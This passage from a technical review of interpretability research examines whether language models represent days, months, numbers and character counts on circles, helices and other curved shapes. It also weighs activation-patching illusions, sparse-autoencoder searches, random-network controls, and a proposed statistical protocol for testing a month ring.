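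A second test on Mistral 7B avoids this problem because it uses a plane that the team found without the date problems, by clustering SAE directions. At layer 8, moving the day around the circle in this plane put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the five-component probe. The plane also worked at layer 6, where the new answer led by 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect there. This is good evidence that Mistral uses positions in that plane.

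There is much less evidence that these models add angles. Engels and colleagues tried 2,100 combinations of angle and radius and concluded that Mistral reads the day from the angle. But seven separate linear readouts, one per day, would also divide the plane into wedges, so this result doesn't show that later layers rotate anything.

Three other findings count against a direct transfer of the toy mechanism. Both larger models fail when the same sums appear as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which is the task the small networks learn. The circle of answers in Mistral appeared only after the team had subtracted other information. The team also didn't find neurons that perform the clock algorithm's multiplications.

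### When a patch opens an unused path

Even a successful intervention can give the wrong idea of how a model works. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, and researchers can copy only the part along a chosen direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

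Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three values h = (x, 0, x) and returns

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first value is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although it would affect the output if it weren't. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in the activations from x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would have produced the same output, but this patch left h₃ unchanged. It got its information about x from the disconnected value, h₁, and changed the output through the dormant value, h₂.

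Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Mary and John are in a store and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. DAS trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way.

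At layer 8, they searched in the MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, and in the residual stream, the activation vector to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
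|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later stages read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, copying one direction had a large effect, but copying all the neurons didn't. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that is disconnected from the MLP's output. Such parts are easy to find because 3,072 neurons feed only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output. The team found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

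Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, objected to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that such directions are an ordinary feature of distributed representations, and that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject correct explanations. When they applied this test to h₃ in the small network, only 20% of the effect remained, and patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8.

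That figure depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled before patching. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and doing so here restores the full effect. But it also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because only the combination 2h₂ + h₃ affects the output. So neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also noted that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed at most 4.2% of predictions, and they considered this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a model often combines several components, so one component can matter without changing the prediction by itself.

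The objections weaken the test, but they don't explain why copying the whole MLP had no effect or why random weights also worked. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might really contain two relevant subspaces whose effects cancel, though they think this is probably uncommon. Either way, a successful patch is not enough to show what the model normally does.

The problem mainly threatens results that rely on a direction trained for its effect inside an MLP. The weekday circles are safer because Engels and colleagues intervened on the residual stream and used only leading principal components in their circular probe. If activations never vary along a direction, that direction is perpendicular to every component with non-zero variance. A leading component therefore can't include an exactly dormant direction, as long as the PCA uses the same kind of inputs as the intervention. Ranking by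 variance is an advantage in this respect, but it gives no protection when researchers push activations far outside their normal range.

### Months added in base ten

The month circle in Llama 3.1 8B does not meet the third standard. Feucht and colleagues found that the model does ordinary addition and then converts the result back to a month. They used DAS, but on the residual stream, and they supported the result with other experiments.

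They first traced the calculation to the MLP at layer 18. Just before it, patching the subspace for either the starting month or the interval changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer worked almost every time. But they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, so the circle seems to form after the model has done the addition. The hidden answer circle in Mistral also appeared late, at layer 25.

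Patching between tasks showed that the model had calculated an ordinary sum when answering questions about months. Copying the answer subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit. In over 60% of the patches into sums, the model gave the predicted total, with or without the extra 100, and it never answered with a month.

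Totals of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. If the model had rotated around a circle of months, the two totals would have been indistinguishable. The team also patched from questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these interventions, the correct total appeared, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

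Llama's addition still partly resembles that of the toy networks. Llama represents the total on several circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. In calendar problems, about 17 of the 28 multiply a response to one number by a response to the other, a kind of product the clock algorithm also needs.

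The steering experiment is more vulnerable to the concern about dormant paths. The team steered calendar answers by moving activations around these number circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their usual size, which pushes the model well outside its normal range. The results from patching between tasks and removing neurons don't depend on such a large change.

These findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues. Moving a starting month around its circle in an early layer could give later layers a different number to add. The circle would then represent the input, and the addition would happen elsewhere. But the two teams studied different models, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not generalise beyond Llama 3.1 8B. They also didn't determine how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

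### Helices, heuristics and ribbons

Researchers also disagree about how language models perform ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods, and add them using a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) instead described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together push the output towards the right answer.

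The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. Two of the 28 neurons in Llama respond to whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Each neuron follows a simple rule, as in the heuristic account, but its response is also a wave with a period of 2. Several such rules can combine to specify a position on several circles. The accounts differ more sharply over neurons whose responses aren't periodic.

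In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared possible shapes statistically instead of by eye. They studied addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using activation vectors from the last token before the answer. Each case combined a model, a task, a layer, a preprocessing method and a concept, such as the units digit of the answer.

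For each case, they first found the directions along which the average vectors for different values varied more than chance would predict. Within that subspace, they fitted six shapes, including a line, a circle, a helix and a torus, and compared them with a smooth cubic curve with no repeating part. They scored each shape by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the ways the shape could lie in the subspace. This score penalises unnecessary flexibility. A shape normally had to make the data about 150 times as probable as the cubic curve did.

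A shape they called a ribbon scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, and the torus in 230. The circle won only four and the plain helix two. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number v, so its coordinates are combinations of

v, cos ωv, sin ωv, v cos ωv and v sin ωv.

It can therefore fill five dimensions, and no flat plot can show all of it.

This doesn't refute the helix, because the ribbon includes the plain helix as a special case. With up to 10,000 problems, even a small systematic change in radius could decide the comparison. The candidate helix also had only one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has several, so their full shape wasn't tested. Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a refinement of the helix account.

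They next tested whether each shape belonged to the concept itself or came from related concepts. For example, when a model multiplies 23 by 17, the product of the units digits, 21, already determines that the answer ends in 1. The average vector for each final digit is therefore a weighted mean of the average vectors for the units-digit products that end in it, and it can inherit their geometry. The team removed the related concepts' directions and checked whether the shape's advantage over the cubic curve increased. It did in 253 of 1,330 cases (19%), and they counted those shapes as "owned" by the concept and the rest as inherited.

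Whether a shape was owned or inherited did little to predict whether the model used it. The team removed the directions each shape occupied and compared the change in the correct answer's logit with the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size. The difference was at least 0.5 in 41% of the owned cases and 42% of the inherited ones. An inherited shape can therefore affect the output, even if researchers have attached it to the wrong concept.

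Only 46 of the 1,330 cases (3.5%) passed every test. This rate is not an estimate of how many published shapes are real, because the thresholds were strict, the same concept appeared in up to 15 cases per model, and the study covered only one token position. Some concepts were also almost certain to fail the ownership test because they are so closely related to other concepts by arithmetic.

The interventions suggest how much a named shape can leave out. Removing the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, while removing the whole subspace in which the concept was readable lowered it by 12.6. The shape used at most five dimensions, and the whole subspace had a median of nine. For addition, the shape accounted for 70% of the effect in GPT-J but only 32% in Llama. Random subspaces control for general disruption but, as Kumar and colleagues note, don't rule out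 dormant paths.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Some of the best evidence that a large model uses a curve comes from a task without modular arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, compare that count with the width and work out whether the next word fits.

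The researchers found the mechanism without looking for a curve in a plot. They first made little progress with probes and patching. They then mapped how features from a learned dictionary affected one another, and found ten that were active at different ranges of the character count. Because neighbouring features overlapped, they suspected that each feature covered part of a continuous curve.

The model's average activation vectors after layer 2, one for each count from 1 to 150, formed a curve. The first six principal components of these averages explained 95% of the variance. The curve looked like a helix in the first three components and had a more complicated twist in the next three. A long random walk would have 91% of its variance in its first six components, so the high percentage alone is weak evidence of how the model counts.

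Their interventions are more informative. Removing the leading components greatly increased the prediction error only when the next token was a line break. A general disruption of the model should have worsened other predictions too. They also took a sentence that had reached 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six plotted dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

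The extra dimensions help the model distinguish nearby counts. Separating 150 positions along a straight line would require some vectors to be much longer than others. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

A curve also lets a model compare two counts by rotation. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count so that each position lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product of the rotated count and the line width is then largest when the end of the line is near. In one dimension, a linear map could only stretch or shift the positions, and the dot product would have no such peak. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the space left.

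This is similar to the last step of modular addition in the toy networks, where a dot product identifies the answer at the matching angle. The same principle therefore seems to apply, although the shape isn't exactly the same. The character count lies on an open curve in six dimensions, which several attention heads build together.

The number of characters remaining has a smaller range, and two components capture 92% of its variance. A flat plot therefore shows this quantity well, although it shows another quantity in the same calculation poorly. As before, removing the two components had a large effect only on line breaks.

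### Ordered quantities in open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the activation vectors for each value of several ordered quantities and counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

| Quantity | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
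| Column in a table | 1 |
| Row in a table | 1–4 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 |

The column results support the view that some structures really are simple. But a count of 1 doesn't always mean that the values lie in order along a line, because one outlying value can account for most of the variance. In Gemma 2 2B, the average vector for bracket depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical.

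The magnitudes of numbers showed no clear order in the leading components. Yet replacing the first three components with those from a different magnitude made it much harder for a linear probe to read the magnitude, while replacing three random directions usually had almost no effect. Information can therefore be concentrated in a few dimensions without forming a recognisable curve. As Bassi and Tomar point out, the experiment measured the probe's accuracy, not the model's behaviour, so it meets only the first standard.

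In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix for the character count in Llama 3.1 8B and also measured behaviour. The first three principal components explained 96.8% of the variance of the averages, compared with 83% for a random walk. Removing these components made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect.

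However, the random control is weak. Three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.07% of the variance on average, so removing them barely changes the vector. A stricter comparison would remove the same amount of variance along directions unrelated to the count.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether making the helix more regular would improve the model. They trained a small set of added weights to bring the activations closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. This result links the helix to the model's behaviour more closely than a plot could.

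But the regular shape alone wasn't enough. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. The same happened with the number circles that Llama uses for months. On questions with totals up to 96, training only the geometry of the circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, while copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%.

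Training must therefore have affected the answers partly by changing something outside the circles. On the months task, copying the 16 directions with the largest differences between the trained and original models recovered most of the improvement. The relevant change was low-dimensional, but most of it was outside the planes the researchers had chosen to train.

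## Searches and controls that do not depend on the eye

Automatic searches can find structure in many more dimensions than a plot can show, but each still depends on a human choice, such as which concepts to label or which shapes to try. These searches also need controls, because some common measures of interpretability give similar results for trained networks and networks with random weights.

### Fitting a curve without choosing its shape

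The Manifold Probe looks for every smooth function of a concept that a linear readout can recover from a model's activations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) tested it on Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States.

An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the release year z, from the activation vector x. The Manifold Probe also chooses the target. It searches for a function f and a readout w·x + b that minimise

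Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The last two terms penalise large weights and wiggly functions. The method fixes the mean of f at 0 and its variance at 1, since a constant would otherwise be trivial to predict. It then looks for the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it uses regression to find the direction uₖ in which the activations move with each function. The output is a curve,

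φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …,

or a sheet if the concept has two coordinates. It can have as many dimensions as there are functions that the activations predict.

For release dates, the best function was almost the year itself, which earlier work had already found. But the top five functions roughly separated the decades after a rotation that made them easier to interpret. Their readouts explained 34% to 44% of the variance on held-out works. For places, Modell rotated 32 functions, and many of them picked out individual states.

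A flat map of latitude and longitude would miss most of this structure. It's less clear that the structure is a sheet bent through 32 dimensions, because a model with a separate yes-or-no feature for each state would give much the same result. The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations. Release dates aren't independent in this way, so a readout for the 1960s could partly depend on musical genre.

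Modell also added points on the time curve to the model's activations, which made the model more likely to give a release date near the chosen year. However, Modell multiplied each point φ(z) by 100 before adding it. Under the method's definitions, φ(z) is the average displacement for year z, so the added vectors were about 100 times the natural size. The experiment used only three dimensions of the curve and compared steering with no steering, rather than with steering in a random direction.

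These results support the probe, as does a proof that it would recover the right curve with unlimited data if its assumptions hold. The probe has no comparable test on planted curves, and it may need tens of thousands of examples. For smaller datasets, Modell suggests reducing the activations with PCA first, which would bring back the preference for high-variance directions.

### A cone around each concept

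*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits the same simple shape to every concept: a cone cut off at both ends, called a capsule. The method starts with activation vectors from inputs that people have labelled with a concept, such as images that contain stripes. It scales the vectors to length one and averages them to get the cone's axis. The largest cosine distance between any vector and the axis sets the cone's width, and the shortest and longest original lengths set where it is cut off.

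The team fitted about 260,000 capsules, mostly with 50 examples each. On average, 94.3% of new examples of the concept fell inside. This sounds like evidence that concepts have this shape, but almost any shape would give the same figure. If 50 fitting examples and one new example come from the same distribution, the new one has a 1 in 51 chance of being the furthest from the axis and a 2 in 51 chance of being the shortest or the longest. If angle and length are independent, it falls inside with probability

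(50/51) × (49/51) = 94.2%.

With 100 fitting examples, the same calculation gives 97.0%, and the team found 97.1%.

Their second measure, which is more informative, is the share of examples inside the capsule that have the concept, when equal numbers with and without it are tested. A useless capsule would score 0.5. Groups of related words averaged 0.79 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but visual concepts scored only 0.50 to 0.55. In one image encoder, the average score of 0.504 implies that about 93% of images without the concept also fell inside.

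Capsule Lens works in any number of dimensions, but it describes a shape using only one axis and the spread around it. A ring of weekdays around the axis and a solid cone could have identical capsules. Capsule Lens also plots how many examples lie within each angle of the axis, which revealed two clusters for "stripes". This curve can't identify a ring either, because it ignores where the points lie around the axis.

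Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the capsule shape for its simplicity. They mainly use it to track changes during training. In one experiment, the capsule for "minute" narrowed while a model learned to solve maths problems.

### Directions that recur in different dictionaries

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions, at most K, from one fixed list. They prove that this list is essentially unique if inputs combine the directions in enough ways. Any smaller list that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some inputs.

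Researchers can't check this directly because they don't know the list. Peng and colleagues therefore worked out what SAEs of different sizes should find. If pⱼ is the share of inputs on which feature j is active, with the most common features first, a good SAE with m directions should recover feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …),

where C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

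The team tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions, trained on two models that each turn a passage of text into one vector. In SAEs with 4,096 directions, about 70% of the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components from the same data shared at most 15%.

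These results count against the view that SAE directions are mostly accidents of training. They are weaker evidence for separate directions, because a circle could also produce matches. Suppose two SAEs each cover the same circle with four evenly spaced directions, starting from different points. Each direction in one SAE is within 45° of a direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. All four would count as matches even though both sets are arbitrary.

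The theorem also guarantees much less than the team found. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of m. For m = 4,096, that is 64, ignoring constants, while the team found about 2,900 matches. The team's simulations also recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

This approach finds one direction at a time, so it can't identify a curve. But it found relations that a scatterplot would probably miss. In the largest SAE for one model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a special case of another. One chain of these pairs ran from food to potatoes to hash browns.

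### Finding curves from what is active together

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for curves without using labels, by grouping SAE directions according to when they are active. Directions that cover different parts of a curve may rarely be active at the same time, so a method that looks only for directions active together would miss the connection between them.

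The team recorded whether each direction was active (sᵢ = 1) or not for many inputs, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In its usual form, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

Here hᵢ reflects how often direction i is active, and Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly directions i and j tend to be active together or separately, once the model has accounted for the other directions. Directions with strong links of either kind form a group, and the SAE terms for that group give a cloud of points.

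They tested the method on mixtures of known shapes planted in 128 dimensions. The groups matched the planted shapes, and the reconstructions had the right geometry for every type. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search recovered curves that the team had already found using labels, including days, temperatures and colours, and it also found some new ones. The colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it.

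Bhalla and colleagues conclude that similar directions alone are not always enough to find a curve, but Engels and colleagues had found that grouping by direction worked in their search and grouping by joint activity didn't. The difference may come from the Ising model, which uses exclusion as well as attraction and separates direct links from indirect ones.

| | What people supply | Largest structure it can describe | Tested on |
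|---|---|---|---|
| Modell | Activations and the concept's value for each | No fixed limit; 32 dimensions examined | Dates and places in Llama 2 7B |
| Tang and colleagues | Examples of a named concept | One axis and a spread around it | Real words and images |
| Peng and colleagues | Activations | One direction at a time | Simulated features and two text models |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Activations and an SAE | As many dimensions as the group has directions | Planted shapes and Llama 3.1 8B |

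### The list of possible answers

An automatic search can only choose from the answers it allows. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared seven arrangements for dates, durations and other quantities. These were two kinds of line, two semicircles, two circles and a set of equally spaced clusters. Each arrangement specifies a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels, and the method finds a linear map W that minimises

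Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².

The team then measured how well the distances matched for new examples. After fitting more than 60,000 arrangements, they found circles, lines and clusters. They could not have found a torus, because it wasn't on the list. The main analysis also used only three dimensions, the fewest that could hold all seven arrangements, although more dimensions gave similar results.

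The best-scoring shape can depend on which candidates are tested. When Kumar and colleagues included a ribbon among their candidates for arithmetic, it beat the circle in nearly every case. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can also be close, so they used significance tests to decide whether the best arrangement was really better than the rest.

Some methods search for structure without a preset list of shapes. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions and finds a few directions of variation within each. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) automatically searches an autoencoder's weights for groups of interacting features. It reports that most concepts are linear, but that judgement came from looking at visualizations of the groups.

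After any search without labels, people still have to decide what each group represents. They are more likely to recognise and publish a group that contains the days of the week than one whose members seem unrelated.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A search that finds a structure should also show how often it would find one as good when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs of people. It recommends running the whole analysis on B null models and calculating

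p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

The choice of null model determines what the test can show. Shuffling the labels tests whether they matter. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to the word embeddings. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these cannot test a ring in a PCA plot, because rotating every point together preserves all the distances and the plot would show the same ring.

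Comparing a result with chance can be very misleading. In one paper, linear probes trained on 1,000 film reviews predicted whether a review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review.

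A second test used place names and Pythia-160m. Linear probes on the model's word embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, probes still explained about 38%. The trained model did significantly better in its last layers. Those layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than their scores would suggest against a baseline of zero.

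SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described what activated each of 100 directions, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated that direction.

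In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs often reconstructed the activations of both versions similarly well, too. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones, so the measure can sometimes detect the effects of training.

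The random networks' features were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few words. A good description score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the network learned it.

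### Polytopes made of nonsense

Random controls have also undermined a claim about high-dimensional shapes. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reported that categories such as kinds of animal form polytopes, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra. It also reported that the direction for a broad category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between that direction and the one for a narrower category, such as "mammal".

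In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each made of roughly 100 unrelated objects. The plots showed the same perpendicular directions and polytopes, as did plots for real categories in a model with untrained output vectors. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

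One cause is whitening, a step that rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This makes them as close to perpendicular as possible. Suppose the vectors a, b and c are perpendicular and have length one, and someone invents a category whose direction is their average, g = (a + b + c)/3. Then

g · (a − g) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

so the category is perpendicular to its difference from any member, whatever the words mean. Real models have too many words for all the vectors to be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions in the 2,048 dimensions of the model that Park and colleagues studied have a typical cosine of only 0.02.

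Golechha and colleagues mainly compared plots, so real categories might still differ from nonsense ones by a measurable amount too small to see in the plots. Their result shows that the reported shapes are not evidence that the model learned these categories, but it doesn't show that the model ignores them.

### A protocol for one ring

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model arranges the twelve months in a ring. Before looking at activations, the researcher writes down which model, layers, sentences, preprocessing and scores to use. The plan covers 40 ordered concepts in 12 layers, which makes 480 tests. Some of the concepts, such as the letters of the alphabet, don't wrap around, so the researcher can use them to measure how often the method finds a ring where none should exist. The paper reports all 480 results.

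For each layer, the researcher averages the activation vectors for each month and subtracts the overall mean, which gives twelve vectors μₘ. The first score measures how much of their variance follows a single yearly cycle:

R = 6(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) / Σ‖μₘ‖²,

where u = (1/6) Σ μₘ cos(2πm/12) and v is the same with sines. The second score, G, is the squared distance between December and January divided by the average squared distance between the other eleven pairs of neighbours. Neither score requires a plot.

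| Arrangement | R | G |
|---|---|---|
| Months in random order | 18% on average | About 1 |
| Open random walk | 63% | 11 |
| Closed random walk | 63% | 1 |

To test R, the researcher shuffles the month names among the twelve average vectors 9,999 times. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences would only test whether the months differ at all. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 480 tests gives 0.000104, and the smallest possible p with 9,999 shuffles is 0.0001, so a very strong result can still pass. Even a perfect ring of weekdays couldn't pass this way, because seven days have only 360 distinct circular orders, and about 1 shuffle in 360 would reproduce the true order and score just as high. A researcher could instead shuffle all the concepts together, record the highest R in each complete search, and compare the real result with those maxima.

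Shuffling the labels can't rule out an open arch, because an open random walk and a closed one have exactly the same R, and both score much better than a random order. G separates them, but it also depends on how quickly similarity fades, so the researcher needs a smooth null model that fits the data. An open sequence has a G of 3.4 if similarity fades exponentially over three months, but only 1.6 if it fades over one month. The researcher estimates the rate from pairs of months that don't span the new year, simulates open sequences with the same rate and amount of noise, and counts how many have a G as low as that of the real data.

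Suppose R is 55% and G is 1.1, and both pass. The paper should then state that 45% of the variance between months doesn't follow an even yearly cycle. The researcher can find how much of the variance lies outside the ring's plane by projecting the twelve averages onto the plane of u and v and measuring what is left over. This can be at most 45%, and it is less if the months are unevenly spaced within the plane. The paper should also give the ring's share of the variance among individual activation vectors, which may be much smaller because averaging removes most other differences between sentences. Repeating the analysis with the trained embeddings but random later layers shows whether the ring was already in the embeddings.

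The last step is to intervene. On questions such as "What month comes after January?", the researcher moves the activation for January to April's position on the ring and checks whether the answer changes from February to May. This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all, since any large disruption could change the answer.

The control uses pushes of the same length in random planes. The twelve averages span eleven dimensions, and the ring's plane takes up two, so the researcher draws the control planes from the other nine. Planes drawn from the whole activation space would be too weak a control, like the random subspaces that Todd and colleagues used. If moving around the ring gives the predicted month in 70% of cases and the control pushes do so in 10%, the model is probably using the ring. If the control pushes also change many answers to other months, the model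 may be using dimensions that the two-dimensional plot omits.
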